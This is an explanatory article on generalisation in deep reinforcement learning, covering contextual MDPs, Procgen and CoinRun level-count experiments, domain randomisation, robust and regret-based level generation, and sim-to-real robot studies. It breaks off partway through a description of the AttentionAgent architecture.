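# Generalisation in deep reinforcement learning: making training and test contexts similar versus handling their differences

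## Training contexts, test contexts and two ways to close the gap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen or the joint angles of a robot, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, such as one attempt at a game level. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, so the agent can learn from raw images.

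Traditionally, researchers tested an agent in the same environment in which it had trained. A high score there may reflect either skill at the task or a memorised route. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment that separates the two. They trained agents on video games whose levels always came in the same order. An agent began at level one, moved on when it succeeded and started over when it failed. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

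Zero-shot generalisation is an agent's performance in versions of an environment that it has never trained in or had data from. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set out a common language for research on it and categorised the methods for improving it. Most of these methods either make training more like the test or help the policy handle the remaining differences.

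### The contextual Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function and a distribution of starting states. If the agent cannot perceive the whole state, the model also includes an observation function, which maps the state to what the agent observes.

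An MDP describes one environment, but a theory of generalisation must cover many. The contextual MDP, which Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor introduced in 2015 and Kirk and colleagues extended, therefore adds a context, meaning whatever stays fixed within an episode but varies between episodes. Examples include the level of a game, the friction of a floor and the wallpaper behind a robot arm. Formally, the state becomes a pair (s, c), where c is the context, and the transition function gives probability zero to any step that changes c. Fixing c yields an ordinary MDP. The context can affect everything in that MDP except the set of actions, which all contexts share. The agent may or may not be able to observe c.

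*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes noise that changes at every time step, such as jitter in a sensor, from lasting differences between environments, such as a heavier robot or a worn motor. Only the lasting differences count as contexts here.

Procgen, a suite of sixteen generated games released by Cobbe and colleagues, is the standard example. A program builds each level from a random seed, which determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when creatures and objects appear. Each game is one contextual MDP, and the seed is the context. In the easy setting, which Kirk and colleagues use as their example, an agent trains on a fixed set of 200 levels for 25 million steps, and its score is its average return on levels from the full distribution. The harder default setting uses 500 training levels and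 200 million steps. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because generalisation begins to take effect at about that size, but agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis that follows the same two protocols, notes that strong standard algorithms leave a significant gap in all sixteen games.

Procgen is one case of a general problem called zero-shot policy transfer. The problem is defined by a contextual MDP, a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The learning algorithm gets a fixed amount of experience in the training contexts, and the aim is a policy with the highest possible average return in the test contexts. The policy cannot be trained further in the test contexts, but it can remember the current episode and adapt its behaviour to what it has observed so far, because this happens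 within a single attempt.

The restriction can look artificial, since a deployed robot could in principle go on learning. *Kirk and colleagues* give several reasons to keep it.

Current algorithms need a great deal of experience and make dangerous mistakes while they gather it, so most training has to happen in simulation or on stored data. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, gives examples where trial and error could harm a patient, wreck industrial equipment or endanger other road users. Even an agent that keeps learning has to be tolerably good when it is first deployed. Where a safety check or audit of the policy is expensive, each later update would mean repeating it. Kirk and colleagues concede that real projects will often be able to relax the rule, for instance by using some data from where the agent will be deployed. They defend the strict version as a base to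 which engineers can add whatever else they have.

### Measuring the gap

The common measure of failure is the generalisation gap:

gap(π) = R_train(π) − R_test(π)

Here π is the policy, and R_train(π) and R_test(π) are its average returns in the training and test contexts. An example with invented returns shows how the measure can mislead.

| Policy | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
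| A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The random policy has the smallest gap but is useless. Cobbe and colleagues point out that in some Procgen games the gap is likewise small only because the agents play badly in both training and test. The gap also depends on how hard the two sets of contexts are, so it shrinks if the test levels happen to be easier than the training levels, even when the policy is no better.

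Training return alone is no better a guide, because it would rank A above B. Zhao and colleagues found that, on simulated robot tasks, researchers' habit of ranking algorithms by training return led to the wrong choice when the aim was to generalise.

That leaves the test return, which ranks the three policies sensibly, though the gap can still be useful as a second measure. If A had scored 7 in the test, it would be the better policy there, but its gap would be 2 against B's 0.5. Someone choosing between the two training methods for a new task might still prefer B's, because its training performance predicts later performance more reliably. Kirk and colleagues accept this argument, since benchmark games seldom resemble the eventual task, but they recommend test return in a well-specified setting as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. Lowering the gap is not in itself an improvement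 if the method does so by making the agent worse in training.

### What a context can change

A context can change four parts of the problem, as a self-driving car illustrates. Weather and daylight change the observations, because the same street produces a different image. A new district changes the starting states, which are the positions of the car and everything around it when the episode begins. A wet road changes the dynamics, so the same pressure on the brake has a different effect. A new destination changes the reward.

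When the reward changes between contexts and nothing in the observation indicates the goal, no single policy can succeed in all contexts, so the agent usually needs to receive the goal as an input. Jeen uses a smart thermostat to distinguish changes of reward from changes of dynamics. An agent that learned to hold a building at 22°C faces a new reward if it must now hold it at 18°C, and new dynamics if it moves from a block of flats to an office with the target still at 22°C.

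Researchers have not studied the four kinds of variation equally. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the starting states, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics (many vary more than one). This is largely because changing a simulator's appearance or layout is easier than building one with adjustable physics. Evidence about generalisation therefore comes more from new layouts and appearances than from new rewards or dynamics. Later work has kept the framework and studied some of the less common kinds. For example, in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) hold the reward constant and let the context alter physical properties such as gravity and friction, which the agent does not observe directly.

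How far the test contexts are from the training contexts matters as much as what changes between them. Kirk and colleagues illustrate these distances with two numbers, friction and gravity. In each training episode, one of them takes a value between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. On a chart of friction against gravity, the training contexts form two lines that meet at a corner.

A test with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is interpolation, because it lies within the range of contexts the agent trained on. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 is harder, because the agent has met each value but never the two together, and nothing in its training showed that friction and gravity can vary at once. The survey's term for such unseen combinations of seen values is combinatorial interpolation. (Its general definition, which relies on the convex hull of the training contexts, does not quite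 fit its own example, because the hull here is a triangle and the point at 0.5 and 0.5 lies outside it. A simpler rule, that each value must have occurred in training, does fit.) A test with friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, since both values lie outside the training range. A test with friction 0.2 and gravity 0.5 is also extrapolation, although only its friction lies outside the range.

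In a test of this kind on simulated robots, Jeen trained with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values, then tested at the normal values, which requires interpolation, and at double the normal values, which requires extrapolation.

Procgen does not permit such distinctions because a seed is only a label. Seeds 200 and 201 produce levels no more alike than seeds 200 and 9,000 do. An experimenter can change the number of training levels and little else, so a Procgen score measures generalisation of a broad, unspecified sort. Because the training levels are a random sample of the test distribution, Procgen also leaves out cases where the test contexts come from a different distribution, such as when a policy trains in a simulator and then runs a physical robot. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a policy from standard training to behave correctly at values absent from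 its training, so extrapolation requires some other source of information.

### The survey's two groups, and a third

Kirk and colleagues classify the remedies by where that help comes in.

Methods that increase similarity bring the training data, or the objective of training, closer to what they would be if the agent could train on the test itself. The survey lists these:

- Data augmentation alters the agent's observations during training, for example by cropping or recolouring images. The survey files it here while admitting that one can also see it as a way to teach the policy to ignore something.
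- Domain randomisation draws the parameters of the training environment at random from a chosen range.
- Environment generation learns to produce new training levels. It suits cases in which blind randomisation would mostly yield rubbish, such as mazes with no way out.
- Changes to the optimisation objective alter which contexts count, and how much. One version replays the levels from which the agent has most to learn. Another, robust reinforcement learning, maximises the return under the worst of a set of disturbances.

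Methods that handle differences are based on the idea that a policy fails because it has come to rely on features of the training environment that change in the test. They can be roughly ordered from those that need the most prior knowledge to those that need the least. If designers know which features will change, they can build that knowledge into the architecture, inputs or loss as an inductive bias, an assumption that favours some policies over others. For example, they can remove colour from the image if it will vary and doesn't matter to the task. Without such specific knowledge, they can use standard regularisation, a general pressure towards simpler policies. If neither is enough, they can train in several contexts and have the algorithm learn an invariance, so that inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways produce the same output. The survey also includes online adaptation, in which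 the policy infers what kind of context it is in during the episode and acts accordingly.

A third group of methods fits neither approach. These methods address problems specific to reinforcement learning or improve optimisation without causing overfitting. In reinforcement learning, the training data change as the policy improves. Igl and colleagues found in 2021 that this leaves a network with features that generalise worse, even when its training return is just as high. They addressed this by training a fresh network to copy the old policy, which neither makes the training contexts more like the test contexts nor specifies what the policy should ignore.

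Jeen adopts the two-way split in his thesis, leaves out the third group, and applies the pair separately to changes of reward and changes of dynamics. In his version, methods that increase similarity use a large training set in the hope that it will contain the test context as one more variation, while methods that handle differences include a mechanism for an expected mismatch. A single system can do both, so the categories describe mechanisms better than whole systems. For example, RL² trains a network with memory to adapt from its own recent experience, and Kirk and colleagues list it under handling differences. Jeen does the same for changes of reward, but for changes of dynamics he cites the same work under similarity, because there he stresses the breadth of the training data.

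### What the designer has to know in advance

Both approaches need information that the training contexts alone do not contain, but they need different kinds. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) states that generalising from only a few contexts is impossible without enough structure and prior information.

To make training more similar to the test, a designer has to know how the test may vary. Randomising friction between 0.5 and 1 is a sound plan if the real floor's friction falls in or near that range. The designer need not know how friction affects the right action, because the agent learns that in training. But someone has to think of friction, choose the range and have a simulator in which friction can be adjusted. Jeen considers the need for a simulator the main weakness of domain randomisation, because many real problems have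 no simulator that is close to reality. Altering stored data instead raises a similar difficulty, because the changes must be large enough to represent different dynamics but small enough to remain physically possible, and he knows of no general method for setting these limits.

To handle differences, a designer has to know what will not vary, or what does not matter. Mesbah and Wu (2026) give a small demonstration in *Before We Adapt*, using the survey's contextual MDP. They trained world models, which predict the consequences of actions, in one room of a simple maze and tested the predictions in the other rooms, where the rules of movement were the same. When the input was the agent's map position and direction, errors grew in the new rooms, and most where the coordinates lay far outside the training range. When the input was the distance to nearby obstacles, predictions in the new rooms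 were much more accurate. With both inputs, accuracy was in between.

Distance to an obstacle is close to a stable feature here, meaning one whose relation to the right answer is the same in training and test. The map coordinate is an unstable feature, which helps in training but misleads elsewhere. The models did not learn this difference, because Mesbah and Wu supplied the distances. They call that version an optimistic reference because its design makes it less sensitive to a shift from one room to another. They note that real observations are more likely to mix stable and unstable features.

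Some methods for handling differences require less knowledge of how contexts vary. Methods that learn invariances use examples instead of a designer's list of irrelevant features. Kirk and colleagues specify that this works only if whatever varies among the training contexts is also what varies between training and test, and the test values are not far from the training values. Standard regularisation requires no knowledge of the variation, only the assumption that a simpler policy will generalise better.

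The two kinds of knowledge also fail in different ways. If the test floor has a friction of 0.2, a policy trained on friction between 0.5 and 1 has to extrapolate, and it may perform badly or tolerably well. If a designer removes colour from the images when a key's colour shows which door it opens, the policy loses information it needs in both training and testing, and further training on the colourless images cannot restore it.

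## Making the training environments more like the test

If the training contexts cover all the test contexts, the policy faces nothing new in the test. The designer therefore widens the range of training contexts, such as floors, rooms or game levels, until it includes those in the test. For example, a floor with a friction of 0.2 lies outside a training range of 0.5 to 1 but inside a range of 0.1 to 1. The designer does not have to work out which features are stable, because a feature that misleads the agent somewhere in the range will reduce its reward during training.

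A short calculation makes the argument exact and shows where it can break. The regret of a policy π in a context c is the difference between the best return possible in that context and the return of π:

regret(π, c) = max_π′ R(π′, c) − R(π, c)

Regret is never negative. Let p be the distribution of training contexts and q the distribution of test contexts, and suppose that no context is more than K times as likely in the test as in training. Then

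average regret under q ≤ K × average regret under p

because the change from p to q multiplies the weight of each context by K at most. A policy that does nearly as well as possible across the whole training range must therefore do nearly as well as possible in the test, whatever features its network uses.

The guarantee disappears if the test includes contexts that training leaves out, because then no finite K exists. It also weakens as the training range gets wider. If training spreads friction evenly between 0.2 and 1 and the real floors lie between 0.5 and 0.6, K is 8, so an average regret of 1 in training allows an average regret of up to 8 in the test. The calculation also assumes that the policy does well over all of p, but a real agent trains on a finite sample and may memorise it.

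### How many levels are enough

CoinRun is well suited to measuring this last problem because its designers can generate as many levels as they like. The character starts at the far left and must reach a coin, the only reward, at the far right without touching an obstacle. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) made the game easy enough for a standard algorithm to learn a nearly optimal policy for all levels, given enough training levels and time. A low test score therefore points to the training set rather than the game's difficulty.

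They trained nine agents on sets ranging from 100 levels to an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels saw each one more often. They repeated the experiment five times with newly drawn levels, and ran it with both a small three-layer network and a deeper one called IMPALA. The scores below are evidently percentages of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
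|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks were almost perfect on those levels but failed a third of the new ones. With an unlimited supply, an agent trained on about two million different levels, and the gap between training and test scores almost disappeared. As the training set grew, the small network's test score rose by more than twenty points, while its training score fell by about ten, presumably because it could no longer memorise every level.

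The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the network and the game. IMPALA did as well in the test after training on 1,000 levels as the small network did after 8,000. In a maze game where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, IMPALA with an added memory scored 99 in training but 87 in the test when it had 16,000 training levels. It needed between 64,000 and 128,000 to close the gap.

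A larger training set makes training harder, but only up to a point. In a bigger version of CoinRun with many coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues later found the same rise in many of the Procgen games, using sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They attribute the rise to the easy levels in a varied set, which teach skills that the agent can use on hard ones. They also chose one difficult level in each of eight games and trained agents on it alone for 200 million steps. The average return was zero in all eight games, because random play almost never reached a reward.

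These results are strong evidence for coverage in its simplest form, where researchers can sample as many training contexts as they need from the exact test distribution. The remaining methods are for cases where that distribution is unavailable.

### Domain randomisation

For a physical robot there is no ready-made generator of test contexts, so the designer has to invent one. In domain randomisation, the designer lists the properties of the simulator that may differ in reality, such as masses, friction and sensor noise, and chooses a range for each. At the start of every episode the simulator draws a value from each range. The agent plays the episode in the resulting environment, and the learning algorithm uses experience from all the environments to update one policy. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, express the aim as

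π_DR = arg max_π E_{ξ∼ν} [V_ξ(π)]

Here ξ is the context, a list of parameter values that the simulator draws from the distribution ν, and V_ξ(π) is the expected return of π in the simulator with those values.

*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin et al., 2017) was an influential early demonstration in vision. Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. They gave the objects, table and background random textures, moved the camera and lights, and added irrelevant objects. The images did not look realistic, but the idea was that, with enough variety, a photograph would be just one more variation to the network. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot arm to grasp them. It learned from labelled positions rather than from reward,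 but the same argument applies to a policy that acts on images.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng et al., 2018) applied the idea to simulated physics and to reinforcement learning. A robot arm had to push a puck to a target. Peng and colleagues varied many features of the simulation, including the masses of the arm's links, the damping of its joints, the puck's mass and friction, the height of the table and the delay between actions. They gave the policy a memory so it could adjust to the dynamics it encountered. On the real arm, it succeeded in about nine out of ten attempts, while a policy trained without randomisation or memory never succeeded.

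In both projects people chose the ranges by hand. If a range is too narrow it misses reality, and if it is too wide at the start the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Training begins in a single environment, with every range reduced to one value.
2. In most episodes, the simulator draws every parameter from its current range.
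3. In the rest, it sets one parameter to the edge of its range, draws the others as usual, and records how well the policy does.
4. When enough results have accumulated for an edge, the algorithm compares their average with two thresholds. Above the upper threshold it moves the edge outwards, and below the lower one it moves the edge inwards.

The easy environments come first, so the method produces a curriculum without anyone designing it. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26, the hardest case. (A conventional program worked out the turns, and the policy carried them out.) The hand also kept working when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, neither of which had occurred in training. These were demonstrations rather than controlled tests, but they suggest that training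 on a broad range of environments can also help somewhat outside that range.

Even with this method, someone has to choose which parameters to vary. The method then widens their ranges based on how well the policy performs in simulation, without any information about the real robot's values.

### The worst case instead of the average

Domain randomisation maximises the average return across training contexts, so high returns in common contexts can make up for failure in a rare one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a walking robot's fast gait gets a return of 10 on a dry floor and 0 on ice, while a slow gait gets 6 and 5. If ice makes up 5% of the training contexts, the fast gait averages 9.5 and the slow one 5.95. Domain randomisation therefore favours the fast gait, even though that gait always fails on ice.

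Robust reinforcement learning replaces the average with a minimum:

max_π min_{c∈U} R(π, c)

The uncertainty set U contains all the contexts the designer wants to protect against. Often it is a set of transition functions close to that of a standard simulator. In the example, this objective selects the slow gait, whose worst return is 5. One way to approximate the minimum is to train an opponent that tries to make the robot fail by pushing it.

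Robust methods are attractive because the designer does not need to know how likely each context is. If U contains every test context, the average test return cannot fall below the worst return in U, however the test contexts are distributed. But the policy gives up return everywhere to guard against a context that may never occur, and the loss grows with U. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that robust methods also usually require engineers to change their training systems considerably, which is one reason why domain randomisation is more common.

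The worst-case objective also cannot rank policies if U includes a context in which every policy fails, because the minimum is then the same for all of them. This is a serious problem for programs that generate training levels, since a generator designed to minimise the agent's return can do so by building a maze with no way out.

### Using regret to choose levels

Regret solves this problem, because it compares the agent with what is possible. The following three mazes, with invented returns, show the difference.

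| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard but solvable | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| No way out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that minimises return selects the maze with no way out, while one that maximises regret selects the hard but solvable maze, where the agent has most to gain. The corresponding aim for the agent is minimax regret, meaning the policy whose highest regret in any level is as low as possible. If the generator can produce every test level, the average test regret cannot exceed that maximum, so the factor K no longer matters. (Researchers have since applied minimax regret to agents that learn the wrong goal.)

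Nobody knows the best possible return in a newly generated level. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis et al., 2020) estimates it with a second agent. The paper's method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. One builds a level, for instance by placing the walls of a maze. The other two are agents that attempt the level. The protagonist is the agent intended for use, and the antagonist is the second agent. The estimated regret is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The level builder and the antagonist learn to increase this difference and the protagonist learns to reduce it, so both agents are trained to raise their own returns.

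The level builder gets no reward for an impossible maze, because neither agent can solve it and the difference between their returns is zero. It also gets no reward once the protagonist solves a maze as well as the antagonist, so it has to find a harder one. In the experiments, the mazes became more complex during training, and the protagonist then solved unfamiliar mazes designed by people more often than agents trained on random mazes or on mazes meant to minimise return.

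The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If both agents fail a solvable maze, PAIRED estimates its regret as zero, and the builder gets no reward for producing it. PAIRED guarantees minimax regret only if the three networks reach an equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and training them simultaneously does not ensure that they will.

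*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) selects from randomly generated levels instead of training a builder. It estimates how useful a level is from quantities that the learning algorithm already computes. During training, the agent also learns to predict its return. After each episode, the method scores the level by the average absolute value of the advantage estimates, which measure the errors in these predictions. A high score means that the agent's predictions were far off, so it probably still has something to learn from the level.

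At each episode the method either draws a level that the agent has not played or replays an old one. It chooses the old levels with probability

P(level) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(level) + ρ · P_stale(level)

The first term favours the levels whose scores rank highest. The second favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores are probably out of date. The number ρ sets the balance between the two terms. Choosing levels this way, combined with a data augmentation method, raised the test return on Procgen by more than 76% relative to a standard algorithm.

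In a level where the outcome depends on luck, prediction errors stay large even when the agent has nothing more to learn, so prediction error is not the same as regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) therefore used scores closer to regret. It also updated the policy only on replayed levels and used new levels only for scoring. With these changes, the method has the same guarantee at equilibrium as PAIRED.

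Both methods are meant to match the range of challenges in the test rather than their frequency, so they don't make the average training level resemble the average test level. In Procgen, the test draws all levels with equal probability, and replay moves training away from that. Matching the range makes sense if an agent would otherwise spend most of its time on levels it has already mastered.

### Recent evidence from simulators and robots

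In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) present software for reinforcement learning in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, and report a small experiment that isolates the effect of randomised physics. In the task, a four-rotor drone must balance an inverted pendulum. They trained one policy with fixed physical parameters. For another, every ten episodes they multiplied the mass, inertia and motor response times by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The randomised policy earned slightly less reward during training (398 against 428), but more in 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters (643 against 440).

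The difference in training is too small to mean much, because the returns in each condition had a spread of more than 130. The 46% difference in the test is much harder to dismiss. In a separate hovering task, Haridevan and colleagues trained five policies that differed only in their random seed, and the standard deviation of the final returns was 7% of the mean. If the pendulum task is similar, luck in training is an unlikely explanation. The policy trained with fixed parameters did much worse when the parameters differed by no more than 10% from their training values, which shows how narrow training can be. But the test varied the parameters in simulation, as the randomised training had, so it is weak evidence about physical drones. The same researchers flew a real drone with a policy trained only in simulation, and its average position error was 20 cm. They do not state whether they randomised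 that policy's training, so the flight is not evidence for randomisation.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, with more than 10,000 trials on real robots. It tested a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements, on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as pressing a bell and stacking bowls. In the main experiments, the policies learned by imitation. For each task and setting, the researchers trained the model to reproduce the actions in 100 demonstrations collected in a simulator. They varied one or more features of the simulated scenes, then ran the policies on the real robot without further training. The success rates below are averages over the five tasks, calculated from the paper's results.

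| What varied in the simulated demonstrations | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Every kind of variation helped on average, and all five together helped most. Changes in geometry, such as a higher table, helped more than changes in appearance, perhaps because a policy that reaches to the wrong height fails whatever the background looks like. Most of the benefit in this study came from variation that requires different movements, although domain randomisation is often described as a way of making a policy robust to changes in wallpaper and lighting.

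Jin and colleagues then added reinforcement learning in the simulator, starting from a slightly different model that had also learned from 100 demonstrations per task. That model averaged 5.6% on the real robot. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 33.4% in an unrandomised simulator and to 42.8% in a randomised one. Randomisation helped, but the larger gain came from practice without it. Practice exposes a policy to the results of its own mistakes, which successful demonstrations may never show, and gives it far more experience. The experiment does not separate these two effects, but it shows that a policy can become much better at handling the real world even when its training contexts are not deliberately widened.

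Another result is hard to explain by coverage. The researchers compared scenes that stayed fixed throughout an episode with scenes whose background changed in every frame. The changing scenes produced better policies on all five tasks, by between 2 and 13 percentage points, even though they resembled the test less, since real backgrounds do not change thirty times a second. A plausible reason is that constant change teaches the policy to ignore the background, and data augmentation may have the same effect.

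Making the simulator more realistic is the alternative to making it more varied. Raising the realism of lighting and shadows to a medium setting improved success on the real robot, but raising it further added little. More accurate physics also helped, but less than better lighting and shadows did.

### The costs of a wide range

Variety can make learning harder. On the full range of Procgen levels, Cobbe and colleagues found that the small three-layer network almost completely failed to train. A well-known algorithm called Rainbow also learned almost nothing with its usual settings. The researchers suspected that very different levels produce conflicting updates to the network, making training erratic. Performance improved greatly when they averaged the updates from eight parallel copies of the training process.

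However, more computing power can offset much of this difficulty. Larger networks learned faster on the same games and generalised better. Automatic domain randomisation also helps by introducing difficult contexts only once the policy performs well enough on easier ones. The CoinRun and Procgen experiments show that enough variety can even raise the training score. Variety still makes training more demanding, but these results make a failure with a small network weak evidence against coverage.

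A wide range of randomised parameters can also make a policy too cautious. A single fixed way of walking that has to work on both ice and carpet will be slower on carpet than one made for carpet. This happens even when training succeeds completely, because the objective is to perform well across the whole range. One remedy is to let the policy infer the parameters as it walks and adjust its gait. Another is to choose a narrower range, which requires better information about the test.

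Theory confirms that ignorance about the test is expensive. Fickinger and colleagues restate and tighten a bound, first proved by Chen and colleagues in 2022, for uniform randomisation, which draws all candidate simulators with equal probability. It limits the policy's regret in the real environment. If there are M candidate simulators, all clearly distinguishable from each other, and an episode lasts H steps, the regret is at most of the order of

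M³ log(MH)

If the simulators are not clearly distinguishable, the bound is of the order of √(M³ H log(MH)). In both cases it grows quickly with M, and ten parameters with only two possible values each already give 1,024 simulators. Regret can never exceed H, because the reward in this analysis is at most 1 per step. Ignoring constants, the bound is therefore uninformative for an episode of 1,000 steps once M reaches about 10. It is only an upper limit, and robots trained with many randomised parameters have worked well, so the real regret is often far lower, for reasons the theory does not explain.

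Offline domain randomisation improves the choice of range by using recorded data from the real system. Each record consists of a state, the action taken and the next state. Fickinger and colleagues describe the parameters by a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and select the pair that makes the records most probable:

maximise over μ and Σ: Σ_i log E_{ξ∼N(μ,Σ)} [P_ξ(s′_i | s_i, a_i)]

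(The first Σ is the covariance and Σ_i is a sum over the records.) The agent then trains in simulators drawn from the fitted distribution. They prove that, as the number of records grows, the estimate converges to the true parameters with zero covariance, so with unlimited data the randomisation disappears and the agent trains in one correct simulator. They also cite experiments in which DROPO, a method of this kind, transferred better than uniform randomisation.

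The proof assumes that the real system is one of the candidate simulators and that the records contain enough information to distinguish the candidates. Data from a robot that only stands still, for example, will reveal little about the friction of the floor. The convergence result doesn't establish how many records are enough. Because the method uses data from the test environment, it is not zero-shot generalisation in the strict sense.

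### What the simulator leaves out

Changing the parameter ranges does not help if the simulator cannot produce the relevant variation. A simulator that treats every floor as rigid will never generate a soft carpet, whatever friction values it samples. Engineers can improve the simulator or add random forces as a rough substitute for effects they have not modelled, but they cannot confirm in simulation that they have done enough.

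As and colleagues show with a simple example that even a tiny error can matter when a policy has to obey a safety limit. In their setting, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must maximise its reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. With domain randomisation, the cost checked against the budget is an average over the simulators.

In the example, each of two actions leads either to a state with both reward and cost or to a state with neither. Let ε be a small number, say 0.05. In every simulator, the bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.5 + ε, or 55%, and the cautious action does so with probability 50%. In reality both probabilities are higher by ε, at 60% and 55%. The budget allows a probability of at most 55%. Domain randomisation selects the bold action because it earns more and just meets the budget in simulation, but it exceeds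 the budget in reality, where the cautious action would have met it. This happens however small ε is, so it can happen even when every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality.

The example is weaker evidence against coverage than it first appears. All its simulators have the same transition probabilities, so drawing one at random adds no variety, and the real system lies just outside what they cover. The violation is also small when ε is small. But the example does show that a nearly accurate set of simulators is not enough for safety. A policy that maximises reward under a cost limit tends to go right up to the limit, which leaves no margin for an error in the cost.

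As and colleagues derive how large a margin would be enough:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average mismatch

The mismatch is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the situations the policy visits in simulation. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later costs less weight, and L measures how sharply the expected future cost can change between nearby states. If the right-hand side stays within the budget, the real cost does too.

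Nobody can measure the mismatch without data from the real system, so SPiDR estimates it from how much simulators' predictions differ. At each step, several simulators with different parameters compute the next state from the current state and action, and SPiDR adds the variance of the results, times a constant, to the cost. The policy then avoids situations in which small changes in physics have large effects, such as a turn that nearly tips the robot over. SPiDR is otherwise the same as ordinary domain randomisation.

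SPiDR was tested on a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car, with policies trained only in simulation. Ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both real machines, while SPiDR stayed within the limit on both. The extra caution did not noticeably harm the robot's walking, and it improved the car's driving, because the ordinary policy often drove too fast and overshot its target. With RAMU, a robust method run with its default settings, the four-legged robot followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the others. Tuning might have improved that figure, but the result shows that an objective meant to protect against bad cases does not guarantee good behaviour on a real machine.

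SPiDR's guarantee holds only if disagreement between the simulators reflects their distance from reality. If deterministic simulators all leave out the same effect, they will agree with each other, and the added penalty will be zero where it is needed.

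## Inductive biases that encode what the designer knows

The simplest inductive bias that Kirk and colleagues describe is to remove colour from the image when it will vary and is irrelevant to the task. Domain randomisation would instead present many colours and rely on training to make the policy's behaviour independent of them.

The case for removal is that it gives certainty. Let g be the function that removes colour, so that the policy chooses its action from g(o) instead of the observation o. If two observations o and o′ differ only in what g removes, then

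g(o) = g(o′), so π(g(o)) = π(g(o′))

This is true before training starts and for every colour, including those the designer would not have thought to include when randomising. Training on random colours gives no such guarantee, because the reward constrains the policy only on the colours that appeared in training. The agent also needs experience to learn to ignore colour.

The guarantee covers exactly what g removes. The usual conversion to greyscale is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, which turns a pure red wall into grey level 76 and a pure yellow one into 226. Repainting the wall from red to yellow would therefore still change the input, so the designer would have to deal with brightness as well.

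### Architectures that restrict what the policy can use

Removing an input by hand works if the designer can name it in advance. In a racing game the road moves across the screen, so no fixed set of pixels is irrelevant. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, relied on a weaker assumption, that only a few places in the image matter at any moment. Their network, AttentionAgent, processes each frame as follows:

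1. It shrinks the image to 96 × 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches.
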